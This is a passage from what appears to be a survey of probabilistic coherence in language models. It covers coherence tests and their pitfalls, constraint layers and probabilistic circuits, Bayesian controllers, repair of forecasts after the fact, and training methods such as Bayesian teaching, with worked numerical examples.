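Noise makes all these tests harder to interpret. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes checking whether a credence predicts its own next change. If high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is becoming entrenched in its views. But errors in reading the credences bias this test, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) notes. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.6, but the first reading happens to be 0.65. The next reading will be lower on average. Readings that are too low will likewise tend to be followed by rises, so a model whose credence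 hasn't changed seems to overreact.

A credence also doesn't determine by itself how far it should move in response to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses coin tosses to separate a prediction from the weight of evidence behind it. Suppose two observers start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 50 heads in 100. Both now give the next toss a 0.5 chance of landing heads. If each then sees ten more heads in a row, the first should move to 0.86 and the second only to 0.54. A researcher who knows only that a model started at 0.5 can't tell which response is right.

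### Certainty, and the choice of questions

A model can pass many coherence tests by being certain of everything. Matta and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model stated near-certainty in almost all of its answers. Its conjunction error was only 0.060, because probabilities of 1 multiply to 1. When they measured its confidence by repeated sampling instead, the error was 0.257. The stated probabilities failed badly on a different test because the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers to the same question. The sum of those probabilities differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

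Li and colleagues saw a related effect in Jev, whose average negation error was 0.142 when its answer was close to 0.5 but only 0.018 when close to 0 or 1. They therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to the label. The gap between Jev and Qwen's first-token readings was just as large, so confidence didn't explain it. *Latent Coherence* dealt with the problem by leaving out questions whose correct probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

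A forecaster can also pass some coherence tests without having an opinion. Paleka and colleagues point out that one that answers 0.5 to every question passes the tests for negation and paraphrase. It would fail a test with three mutually exclusive outcomes, because its probabilities would add up to 1.5.

Whether a model appears coherent can depend on which events it is asked about. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule and on whether their probabilities move in the expected direction as a quantity in the question increases. Claude Opus 4.6 never violated the conjunction rule in English but got the direction wrong in 29 percent of cases. The other four models violated the conjunction rule in at most 10 percent of cases and got the direction wrong in 28 to 33 percent.

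### Separate sessions

Most of these tests compare answers from separate sessions, where the model's input doesn't include its earlier answers. Incoherence within one session is a different failure, because the input then does include them. On the 14 stock events, GPT-OSS-120B was incoherent across sessions but almost perfectly coherent within one.

One could argue that incoherence across sessions isn't a contradiction. Unlike a person, who carries beliefs from one conversation to the next, a language model without a memory system computes each answer afresh from its prompt, so there may be no shared belief state behind the answers. The sessions would then resemble the husband and wife who had different credences in rain without either being irrational.

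Matta and colleagues reject this excuse. If a person is asked in one conversation how likely it is to rain, and in another how likely it is to rain and be cold, the second probability still shouldn't be higher than the first, because both questions are about the same world. The comparison with a married couple is also weaker than it looks, since a husband and wife may know different things, while the sessions in these tests use the same network and usually the same evidence.

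A system can also be coherent without remembering its answers. The agent with 1,000 stored atoms could answer every question in a separate session and never contradict itself, because it would consult the same list each time. Incoherence across sessions is therefore evidence that a model's answers don't come from one fixed distribution, or that the method of reading the answers distorts that distribution.

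Coherence within a session is weaker evidence of such a distribution. When a model sees all 14 events together, it can choose probabilities for the four basic ranges and add them to get the other ten. Its answers will fit together even if it made up the distribution just then and would make up a different one next time.

Asking related questions together doesn't always reduce incoherence. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, its negation error was the same as when they sent each one separately. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for a set of related forecasts at once, so results from separate sessions are a better guide to what those users will get.

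## How can coherence be built into a system?

GPT-OSS-120B's 14 stock forecasts were coherent when it saw all the questions at once, but nothing in its structure guaranteed this. A short program could have guaranteed coherence whatever the model answered. The program would ask for only the probabilities of the four basic ranges, divide each by their total so that they sum to 1, and add combinations of them to get the other ten.

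This works because somebody has already listed the atoms and worked out which belong to each event. Other ways to build in coherence can handle more atoms than anyone could list, but they still need a person or another program to specify the claims and how they relate.

### What ordinary networks already guarantee

The last step of most classifiers is a function called softmax. It turns the raw score zᵢ of each option into

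exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

These numbers are all positive and sum to 1, so a classifier that chooses between "rain" and "no rain" this way can't give them 0.6 and 0.5.

The guarantee covers only one list of options at a time. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives an example from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities. When Jev sorted a piece of text into one of 50 specific categories, it gave "distance" a probability above 0.8. When it chose among broad categories, it gave "numeric", which includes "distance", only 0.71. Jev therefore rated the specific category as more probable than the one that contains it, even though each list summed to 1.

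A language model that writes text from left to right applies softmax once for every token. The chain rule then gives the probability of a whole reply:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ given the prompt) = P(t₁ given the prompt) × P(t₂ given the prompt and t₁) × …

The probabilities a language model assigns to all possible replies to a prompt sum to 1, as long as every reply eventually ends. But as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out, these probabilities form a distribution over token sequences, and the user usually wants one over states of the world.

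Suppose a language model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.5 after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" These numbers are coherent as probabilities of text, because each is conditional on a different prompt and no axiom of probability connects them. They conflict only if the reader knows that both questions are about the same weather, so the probabilities of rain and no rain should sum to 1.

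A masked language model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, has a weaker guarantee still. It learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, so it gives a distribution for each word conditional on all the others, and these distributions may not fit any joint distribution. Suppose the text is "She drank some ___ ___", where the first missing word is "hot" or "iced" and the second is "tea" or "coffee". If the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.8 before "tea" and 0.2 before "coffee", the two missing words are correlated. But if it also gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 after both "hot" and "iced", they are independent. No joint distribution over the four drinks has all of these conditional probabilities.

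A model that writes from left to right avoids this conflict because it gives only a distribution for the first word and one for the second word given the first. Its probabilities can still conflict if the prompt reverses the order. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model generally implies different joint distributions depending on whether the hypothesis or the evidence comes first. For example, a model might give rain a probability of 0.6 and then wind 2/3 after "rain", which makes the probability of both 0.4. If it starts with wind, it might give wind 0.5 and then rain 0.7 after "wind", which makes the probability of both 0.35.

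### Does predicting text rule out coherence?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the problem is deeper than a few mismatched answers. A language model asked for a probability predicts the number likely to come next in the text, and he thinks this task can't, in general, produce coherent probabilities. In his example, A and B exclude each other, and the model's token probabilities are spread over three coherent views about how likely they are.

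| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the model always writes the most probable number. It writes 30% for A and 40% for B, since view 1 has the largest weight. But views 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model writes 30% for that. If each ticket pays 100 dollars, the model will buy tickets on A and B for 70 dollars in total, sell one on "A or B" for 30 dollars, and lose 40 dollars whatever happens. Choosing a number at random according to the weights is no better, because the model can then give different answers to the same question.

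Goldstein applies the same reasoning to preferences. If a model's weights are spread over several rankings of three options, it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6, even though every ranking is transitive.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how the weights are spread. If one view had a weight above 0.5, the model would take all three numbers from that view, and they would be coherent. The model could also average the views before it writes anything, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Goldstein thinks a person unsure of the objective chances should answer this way. A model that averaged the views in its reasoning could then put almost all of its token probability on "21%".

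Goldstein replies that training penalizes such certainty, because the text a model learns to predict contains varied answers. This is plausible for a model that has only learned to imitate text, but developers also train models to give good answers, which can concentrate the weights on one number. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, nearly always repeated its answers in Andrews and Sarkar's tests. It was still incoherent, but a wide spread of weights probably wasn't the main reason.

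The argument also assumes that the model's token probabilities are consistent with the meaning of the questions, as they are in the table. If so, a program can restore coherence from outside by reading the weight of each number and calculating the average, because an average of coherent distributions is coherent. Hase, Bansal and their co-authors also take a model's credences from its token probabilities rather than from the numbers it writes. Goldstein objects that these probabilities aren't beliefs, since they don't combine with desires to produce actions as a person's beliefs do. That may be right, but a program can still use them as credences.

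He also accepts that a model could give coherent answers if it answers all the questions in one conversation, because it can see that it has written 30% and 40% and then write 70%. He therefore suggests that a coherent agent might exist within a conversation even if the underlying model isn't one. The argument establishes that a model has no guarantee of coherence if it is uncertain about which probability to write and picks each number separately.

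### Removing the impossible atoms

A constraint layer replaces the last step of a network and gives forbidden combinations of outputs a probability of exactly 0. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues designed one for networks that attach several labels to the same input (*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, 2022).

Many such networks have a separate output for each label and treat the labels as independent. Suppose the outputs for a photo are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal". Every cat is an animal, so these numbers are incoherent. A constraint layer could correct them.

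1. Multiply the independent outputs to get the probability of each atom.
2. Multiply each atom's probability by 1 if the atom obeys the rule that cats are animals, and by 0 if it breaks the rule.
3. Divide by the total that remains, which is 0.72.

| Atom | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.583 |
| Cat, not animal | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal, not cat | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.250 |
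| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.167 |

Adding up the atoms gives 0.583 for "cat" and 0.833 for "animal". In symbols, if q(y) is the network's probability for atom y and c(y) is 1 when y obeys the rules and 0 otherwise, the layer's output is

p(y) = q(y)c(y) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y)c(y) over all the atoms.

Rescaling is the same calculation as conditionalizing on the rule. It differs from projection, which would give both labels 0.65. Projection improves the total Brier score whichever possible atom is true, but rescaling doesn't. If the photo shows no animal, rescaling worsens the score from 0.85 to about 1.03, because it raises the output for "animal". It does guarantee that the true atom gets a higher probability than before, because it multiplies the probability of every permitted atom by 1/0.72. Ahmed and colleagues also keep the layer in place during training, so the network can learn scores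 that suit it.

With 30 labels there are over a billion atoms, too many to list for every photo. Ahmed and colleagues avoid the list by using probabilistic circuits, which build up a distribution from additions and multiplications. Here is a circuit for the earlier weather table, where each square bracket is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

0.5 × [wind] × (0.8 × [rain] + 0.2 × [no rain]) + 0.5 × [no wind] × (0.4 × [rain] + 0.6 × [no rain])

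For rain and wind together, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as in the table. To find the probability of rain with or without wind, we set both wind brackets to 1 and get 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. One pass through the circuit replaces a sum over atoms, which saves a lot of computation when there are many claims.

The shortcut works because every addition in the circuit combines parts about the same claims (smoothness) and every multiplication combines parts about different claims (decomposability). The circuit in a semantic probabilistic layer can also represent correlations between labels, unlike the independent outputs in the cat example.

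The layer has another circuit for the rules, which outputs 1 or 0. If the two circuits have compatible structures, a program can multiply them and calculate Z in time proportional to the size of the result. The earlier hardness results still apply, because some rules require enormous circuits. A fast way to turn every logical formula into a small circuit of this kind would solve the satisfiability problem quickly. But when the rules fit in a small circuit, developers can build it once and use it for every input.

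Ahmed and colleagues report that their layer never broke a rule and was more accurate than competing methods at assigning labels from a hierarchy, finding paths on a map and predicting preferences.

The structure that makes circuits fast also limits which distributions a circuit of reasonable size can represent. Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *Probabilistic Neural Circuits*, tried a compromise in which small neural networks set the circuit's weights based on the values of earlier variables. This makes the circuit more flexible, but it can then quickly sum over the possible values of later variables only. A language model has much the same limitation, since it can easily give the probability of a reply's first word, but finding the probability that the tenth word is "rain" requires a sum over everything that might come before it.

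### Continuous quantities and larger problems

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar layer for continuous quantities, such as the position of a pedestrian who can't walk through buildings. In the paper's simplest example, a point lies in a square of area 4 but outside a forbidden triangle of area 0.5. If a network spreads its probability evenly over the square, the triangle gets a probability of 0.125. The layer changes this to 0 and divides the remaining probability by 0.875.

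For complicated regions, the number to divide by is very hard to calculate in general. Kurscheidt and colleagues make the calculation manageable by describing the distribution with polynomials and cutting the permitted region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Before training, they derive a formula for the number in terms of the polynomial's coefficients. For each new input, the network supplies the coefficients and the program evaluates the formula. The amount of computation still grows with the number of pieces, the degree of the polynomial and the number of dimensions. On a map made from drone footage, the layer gave probability only to places where people could walk, while models without the constraint gave some to forbidden areas.

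*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduced a layer that handles much larger problems but has a weaker guarantee. It ensures that the top-ranked labels obey the rules together, but forbidden combinations can still have nonzero probability.

In one example, a network classifies a shape's colour, form and size, and any shape that is big or yellow must be a circle. Before the system runs, a program works out how each choice restricts the later ones. The layer then fixes the labels in order, so once it has fixed "yellow", the only permitted form is "circle". If the network's top-ranked label isn't permitted, the layer averages the probabilities of the most probable permitted label and the labels ranked above it, then puts the permitted one slightly ahead.

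Suppose the shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, the layer returns 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Yellow now has the highest probability, but the two impossible colours still have a total probability of 0.595, where a semantic probabilistic layer would give them 0. A system can therefore rely on CASPER if it only needs a permitted decision, but not if it uses the probabilities to set prices or weigh risks.

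The weaker guarantee made CASPER much faster than methods with an exact guarantee, which ran out of time on 30-by-30 maps from the game Warcraft. Every path that CASPER produced on these maps was valid, while approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7 percent of the time. CASPER also handled sums of more than a thousand handwritten digits. A permitted answer can still be wrong, though. CASPER solved 66 percent of Sudoku boards, compared with 25 percent for the strongest other method that could handle the task.

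### A probability model around the language model

Constraint layers suit networks with a fixed set of labels, but people ask language models about things that nobody listed in advance. In another design, the language model proposes hypotheses and estimates how well each explains the evidence, and ordinary code calculates the probabilities.

Suppose a program is trying to guess which famous person a player has in mind. The language model suggests three names, and the code gives each a credence of 1/3. The player then says that the person is European. The model estimates that the probability of this answer is 0.95 if the first name is correct, 0.5 if the second is and 0.05 if the third is. The code multiplies each credence by the matching estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. Bad estimates would make these credences inaccurate but still coherent,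 because the code always produces a probability distribution over the three names.

Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM uses a simplified version of this design to play 20 Questions. On each turn, it does the following:

1. The language model proposes a varied set of hypotheses, given the answers so far.
2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates the probability of every answer the player has given. The program drops the hypothesis if any of these estimates is below a threshold.
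3. The program gives equal credence to all the hypotheses that remain.
4. The model suggests several questions, and the program asks the one with the highest expected information gain.

The last step uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The expected information gain is the answer's current entropy minus the average entropy it would have if the program knew which hypothesis was true. In an illustration from Choudhury and colleagues, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, while "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The second answer is also uncertain, but it would remain so even if the program knew who the person was.

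BED-LLM's credences are coherent at each step, but dropping hypotheses doesn't change them as Bayes' rule requires. With a threshold of 0.1, the program in the earlier example would discard the third name and give the other two 0.5 each, even though the answer fits the first name better. The model can also propose new names later in the game, so a hypothesis can go from no credence to some, which conditionalization never allows. Choudhury and colleagues chose the shortcut because a full calculation would need too many calls to the model, and because the model's initial credences were heavily concentrated on a few hypotheses.

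On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. In the version with animals, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45 to 93 percent. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the filter and relied on the hypotheses GPT-4o proposed from the conversation, the rate dropped to 25 percent, since many of those hypotheses contradicted earlier answers. When they kept the filter but had the model predict the answer before the hypothesis, the rate was 70 percent. The order of these predictions therefore affected performance as well as coherence.

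These models are now old. The experiments measured correct guesses, so they don't show how much of the gain came from coherence. Choosing better questions clearly mattered too. When GPT-4o used its own judgment to pick among the suggested questions, its success rate was also 70 percent.

### Should the controller be Bayesian?

Many AI agents have a controller that decides which tool or model to use next, when to ask a person and when to stop. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue that this controller should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning even if the language models it uses don't.

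One argument for making a controller Bayesian, rather than the large language model itself, is practical. A Bayesian language model would have to keep a distribution over its internal parameters, which nobody can do with a reasonable amount of computation. A controller needs credences about only a few things that matter for the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. The other argument is that a model's uncertainty about its next token is often a poor guide to the uncertainty that matters for the task. A model may have little uncertainty about how to phrase an answer but a lot about whether the answer is right, or the reverse.

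Suppose the controller has credence 0.6 that some code works. Releasing working code gains 1, releasing faulty code loses 2, and withholding the code gains nothing. Releasing it has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the controller should withhold it. But it can first run a checker that passes 90 percent of working code and 40 percent of faulty code. If the code passes, the controller's credence rises to 0.54/0.70, or about 0.77, and the expected value of releasing it rises to 0.31. The chance of a pass is 0.7, so running the checker first has an expected value of 0.22. The controller should run it if doing so loses less than that.

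The calculation depends on the figures for the checker. Suppose the controller runs the same checker twice and treats the results as independent evidence. Two passes would raise its credence to 0.88, although the second run added no information. The controller would be coherent but overconfident. Papamarkou and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend updating cautiously, allowing for related evidence, and handing the decision to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile.

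Papamarkou and colleagues also discuss rival approaches. Controllers that just follow prompts work well on short tasks where mistakes do little harm, and there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities worsens their performance. Reinforcement learning can produce good decisions without representing credences. Papamarkou and colleagues think explicit credences become more valuable as tasks get longer and errors more harmful, but they describe their own designs as starting points, not complete algorithms. Their proposal is a reasonable way to keep decisions coherent, though it still needs to be compared with good controllers of other kinds.

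An agent can be incoherent even when each of its components is coherent, as the title of *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) indicates. The paper shows that projecting one component's credences prevents a Dutch book against that component. But two coherent components can still have different credences in rain, and a bettor can then profit by trading between them.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

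A program without access to a model's internals can still collect the model's answers and project them onto the nearest coherent credences. In the rain example, this changes 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45. Forecasters use the same method to make predictions for parts agree with predictions for totals.

Incoherent probabilities can often be made coherent with small changes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) collected sets of nine related probabilities from language models. At most 0.21 percent of the sets were exactly coherent, but the nearest coherent set was usually close. Even a small change can matter, though, if it moves a probability across a threshold at which a program acts.

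Projection always improves the total Brier score of an incoherent set of answers, but it can worsen the score of a single answer, which may be the only one a user cares about. If it rains, the repair above worsens the score for the rain question from 0.16 to 0.2025. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no repair made without knowing the outcomes can guarantee a better score on a single question. The original answer may have matched the true probability, in which case any change would worsen its expected score.

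Paleka and colleagues tested ArbitrageForecaster, a method that corrects a model's answers one at a time. Given a question, it writes related questions and asks the model all of them. It then finds coherent credences that a bettor could use to profit from the original answers, and returns the new credence for the user's question. When the related question is a paraphrase, the method converts the two answers to log odds and averages them.

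ArbitrageForecaster's repaired answers are not guaranteed to be coherent with one another. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When the user asks the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. When the user asks the paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65. The two answers still disagree because each comes from a different set of questions. A program that repaired one fixed set of questions and stored the results would not have this problem.

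Repeating the repair on its own outputs can make the answers more consistent with one another, but each further level of repetition multiplies the number of model calls by 49. That is how many calls it takes to repair one answer once against all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules. They estimated that one level would cost about 2 cents per question and four levels 2,500 dollars, even with the cheap model GPT-4o mini, so they tested only a few rules. The table shows the results on questions from news articles after four levels or, for total probability, four successive repairs.

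| Rule used for the repair | Failures of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% to 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% to 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% to 6%, 27% to 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 27% to 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The repair for negation worked as intended, but it more than doubled the size of violations of the rule for conditional probability and worsened the Brier score. This doesn't contradict the projection theorem, because the program returned only one answer from each set and discarded the others. The model may have answered the negated questions less accurately, in which case combining those answers with the original ones would make the forecasts less accurate.

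Repairing forecasts to satisfy the law of total probability barely reduced violations of that law but gave the best Brier score, perhaps because it made the model consider other relevant events. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repairing forecasts to satisfy one rule doesn't reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules.

Some repairs deal with plain contradictions instead of probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) records what each answer commits the model to and uses a logic solver to check whether the commitments can all be true. If they can't, it gives the conflict to the language model, which may change its latest answer, weaken it, or withdraw an earlier one. The method accepts the change only if the solver finds the new commitments consistent. It stops after a few attempts, such as one to three,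 which limits the extra computation but may leave it without an acceptable repair.

### From ordinary language to a list of claims

All of these guarantees apply only after someone or something has turned sentences into claims and specified how those claims are related. If that translation is wrong, enforcing coherence can make good answers worse. Suppose a model gives "Will it rain tomorrow?" 0.6 and "Will it be sunny tomorrow?" 0.2. These credences are coherent, because the day may be dry and cloudy. A program that treats the questions as opposites will change the answers to 0.7 and 0.3. If the day turns out dry and cloudy, this change will worsen the total Brier score from 0.40 to 0.58.

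It is easy to give a constraint layer an implication that doesn't always hold. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write related forecasting questions and then used another model call to check the logic. Their instructions for the checker included two questions, whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 and whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. A "yes" to the first seems to imply a "yes" to the second, but only if we assume that the world will have at least 6 billion people. A constraint layer that included this implication would assign zero probability to a possible future in which Asia has half of the world's population but fewer than 3 billion residents.

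The translation from the model's words to the state of the world can also go wrong. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example in which a language model had to judge which of several states some evidence pointed to. The model put almost all its probability on the phrase for state B, perhaps because two of the five pieces of evidence closely matched B's description. A separate statistical model that combined all five pieces gave most of its probability to state A. The language model's probabilities summed to 1 after rescaling, so a check on the list of states would have found nothing wrong.

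In a narrow system, such as one that sorts photos into known categories, a person can inspect the list of claims and rules. For open-ended questions, another language model usually has to translate the text into claims and rules, with no guarantee that the translation is correct. Its mistakes may also be harder to notice than ordinary incoherence, because once a program enforces a false rule, all the answers agree with that rule and pass any coherence test that uses it.

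## How can a model be trained to be coherent?

A built-in constraint covers only the claims somebody has listed, and it does harm if the list is wrong. Training might avoid both problems, because a model that learned to keep its credences consistent could do so for claims nobody had listed. Language models don't reliably learn to do this from predicting text, and more text may not help.

### Why predicting text isn't enough

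Dragonevskiy proves that a perfect text predictor can be incoherent even if every author it learns from is consistent. Suppose half of the texts come from an author who asserts a claim, and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes formally 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, which makes the correlation between style and author 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal text comes from the first author is

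(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

For an informal text it is 0.3. A model that predicts these texts perfectly therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one.

A bettor can ask informally and buy a ticket on the claim from the model for 0.30, then ask formally and sell it back for 0.70. The bettor keeps 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. The two trades have a total stake of 2, so the profit is 0.2 per unit. In general, a correlation of ρ allows a profit of ρ/2 per unit of stake. A test in only one style would not detect the problem, because the model's probabilities for the claim and its negation add up to 1 in each style (0.7 and 0.3 when asked formally, 0.3 and 0.7 when asked informally).

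Averaging over the model's token probabilities would restore coherence in Goldstein's example, but it doesn't help here because those probabilities change with the style of the prompt.

The predictor has arguably made no mistake, because in these texts a formal style is evidence that the first author is writing, and a coherent agent should condition on its evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that once people use the model, the user chooses the style of a question, so the style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Text prediction can't teach the model this difference, because the training objective never compares the model's credences in the same claim across two styles. More data or a larger network would only bring those credences closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

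The reply is convincing for equivalent wordings, but some wordings aren't equivalent. Someone who asks "Has the strike ended yet?" probably knows there was a strike. Dragonevskiy therefore applies the law of one price only to wordings that the system's operator has declared to have the same meaning. The theorem also covers only text prediction. Developers then train models to answer questions well, which could shrink the gap.

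Dragonevskiy found that incoherence remained in versions of Qwen2.5 that had already had such training. Each model judged the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The average profit from betting across the two formats was 0.151 per unit of stake for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 for the 3-billion model and 0.064 for the 7-billion model. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers. These results fit the theorem but don't confirm it, since a model that understood Russian less well could show the same pattern.

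Consistent training texts don't guarantee coherence within a single style either. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language that can only express which of two objects comes first, and the models' credences were incoherent. A possible cause is a voting paradox. Suppose three authors rank three objects as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, but no ranking agrees with all three majorities. A model with a credence of two thirds in each majority view is still coherent, because its credences match the mix of authors. If it becomes any more confident in all three, its credences add up to more than 2, which is incoherent because at most two of the claims can be true.

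### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Since incoherence costs accuracy, training a model to forecast well might make it more coherent as a by-product. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. One question asked which country would host the 2025 UN climate summit. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

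1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. Without that first 1, a model whose best guess has a probability p of being right can expect a reward of at most p², which it gets by setting q = p. On a hard question with p = 0.1, this is only 0.01, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Adding the 1 raises the expected reward for guessing to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. Setting q = p is still optimal, because the extra reward doesn't depend on q.

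The model became somewhat more coherent, even though this reward has no term for coherence. Its average violation of the ten rules from Paleka and colleagues fell by about 15 percent, from 0.031 to 0.026. The paper's main text reports a 44 percent improvement, but its detailed results don't support that figure. Violations fell by 75 percent for conjunctions and 33 percent for paraphrases, but rose by 46 percent for negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. The reward scores each question separately, so a model can become a better forecaster on average while its answers to a question and its negation become less consistent.

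Training can also improve a model's credences without improving its decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on problems whose correct probabilities they could calculate. The model also had to make a decision, given the penalty for each kind of error. For example, if the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed case, the model should raise the alarm when the probability of a case is above 0.3.

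Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but it improved decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities nearly as inaccurate as before. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision. Using half of the examples for each reward improved both the probabilities and the decisions. In another method, the model stated a probability first and was then rewarded for choosing the decision that fitted it. This worked well when the model could see that probability, but the gains were smaller when it couldn't.

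### Imitating a Bayesian program

A developer can also train a model to copy a program that already updates correctly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task for which such a program is easy to write. A simulated traveller has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The Bayesian program starts with equal credence in each of 624 possible sets of preferences and conditionalizes on every choice.

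Qiu and colleagues trained copies of three language models on two sets of conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model picked the right flight after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
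|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program itself was right 81 percent of the time, and random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

The Bayesian program's guesses, though sometimes wrong, make better training examples than the right answers, because the right answers depend on facts that the model couldn't have known. Suppose the evidence so far gives a 0.6 chance that the traveller wants the cheap flight and a 0.4 chance that they want the fast one. Over many such conversations, the right answer is the cheap flight only 60 percent of the time, so a model trained on right answers has to see many examples to find the pattern. The Bayesian program recommends the cheap flight every time, so a single example shows what the evidence supports. With unlimited examples the advantage might disappear,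 since the model could learn the probabilities from the right answers.

A model could copy the program's recommendations without having anything like its credences. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained models, mainly the two copies of Gemma. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses made the same choice as the program 84 percent of the time, and the copy trained on true answers did so 69 percent of the time. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either copy, as one would expect from conditionalization.

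Probes could read credences about the traveller's preferences from the hidden states of both copies, and the credences from the copy trained on Bayesian guesses were closer to the program's. But a network can contain information it doesn't use, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these states. They averaged the hidden states from conversations in which the traveller had, say, a strong preference for low prices, and mixed this average into the hidden states of other conversations. If the model relies on these states, its recommendation should change if the same shift in belief would change the program's, and otherwise stay the same. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 on this test, and the other copy scored 0.52, which is close to chance. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

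They also used the credences from the probes to calculate which flight had the highest expected value. For the copy trained on Bayesian guesses, choosing flights this way raised agreement with the program only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already making nearly full use of those credences. For the other copy, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so that copy had useful information about the traveller that its recommendations didn't reflect.

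Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that even the better copy isn't a genuine Bayesian decision-maker. Its credences were less accurate than the program's, and editing them worked only when the edits covered many tokens and several layers of the network. Still, the effects of these edits are good evidence that training changed more than the model's final answers.

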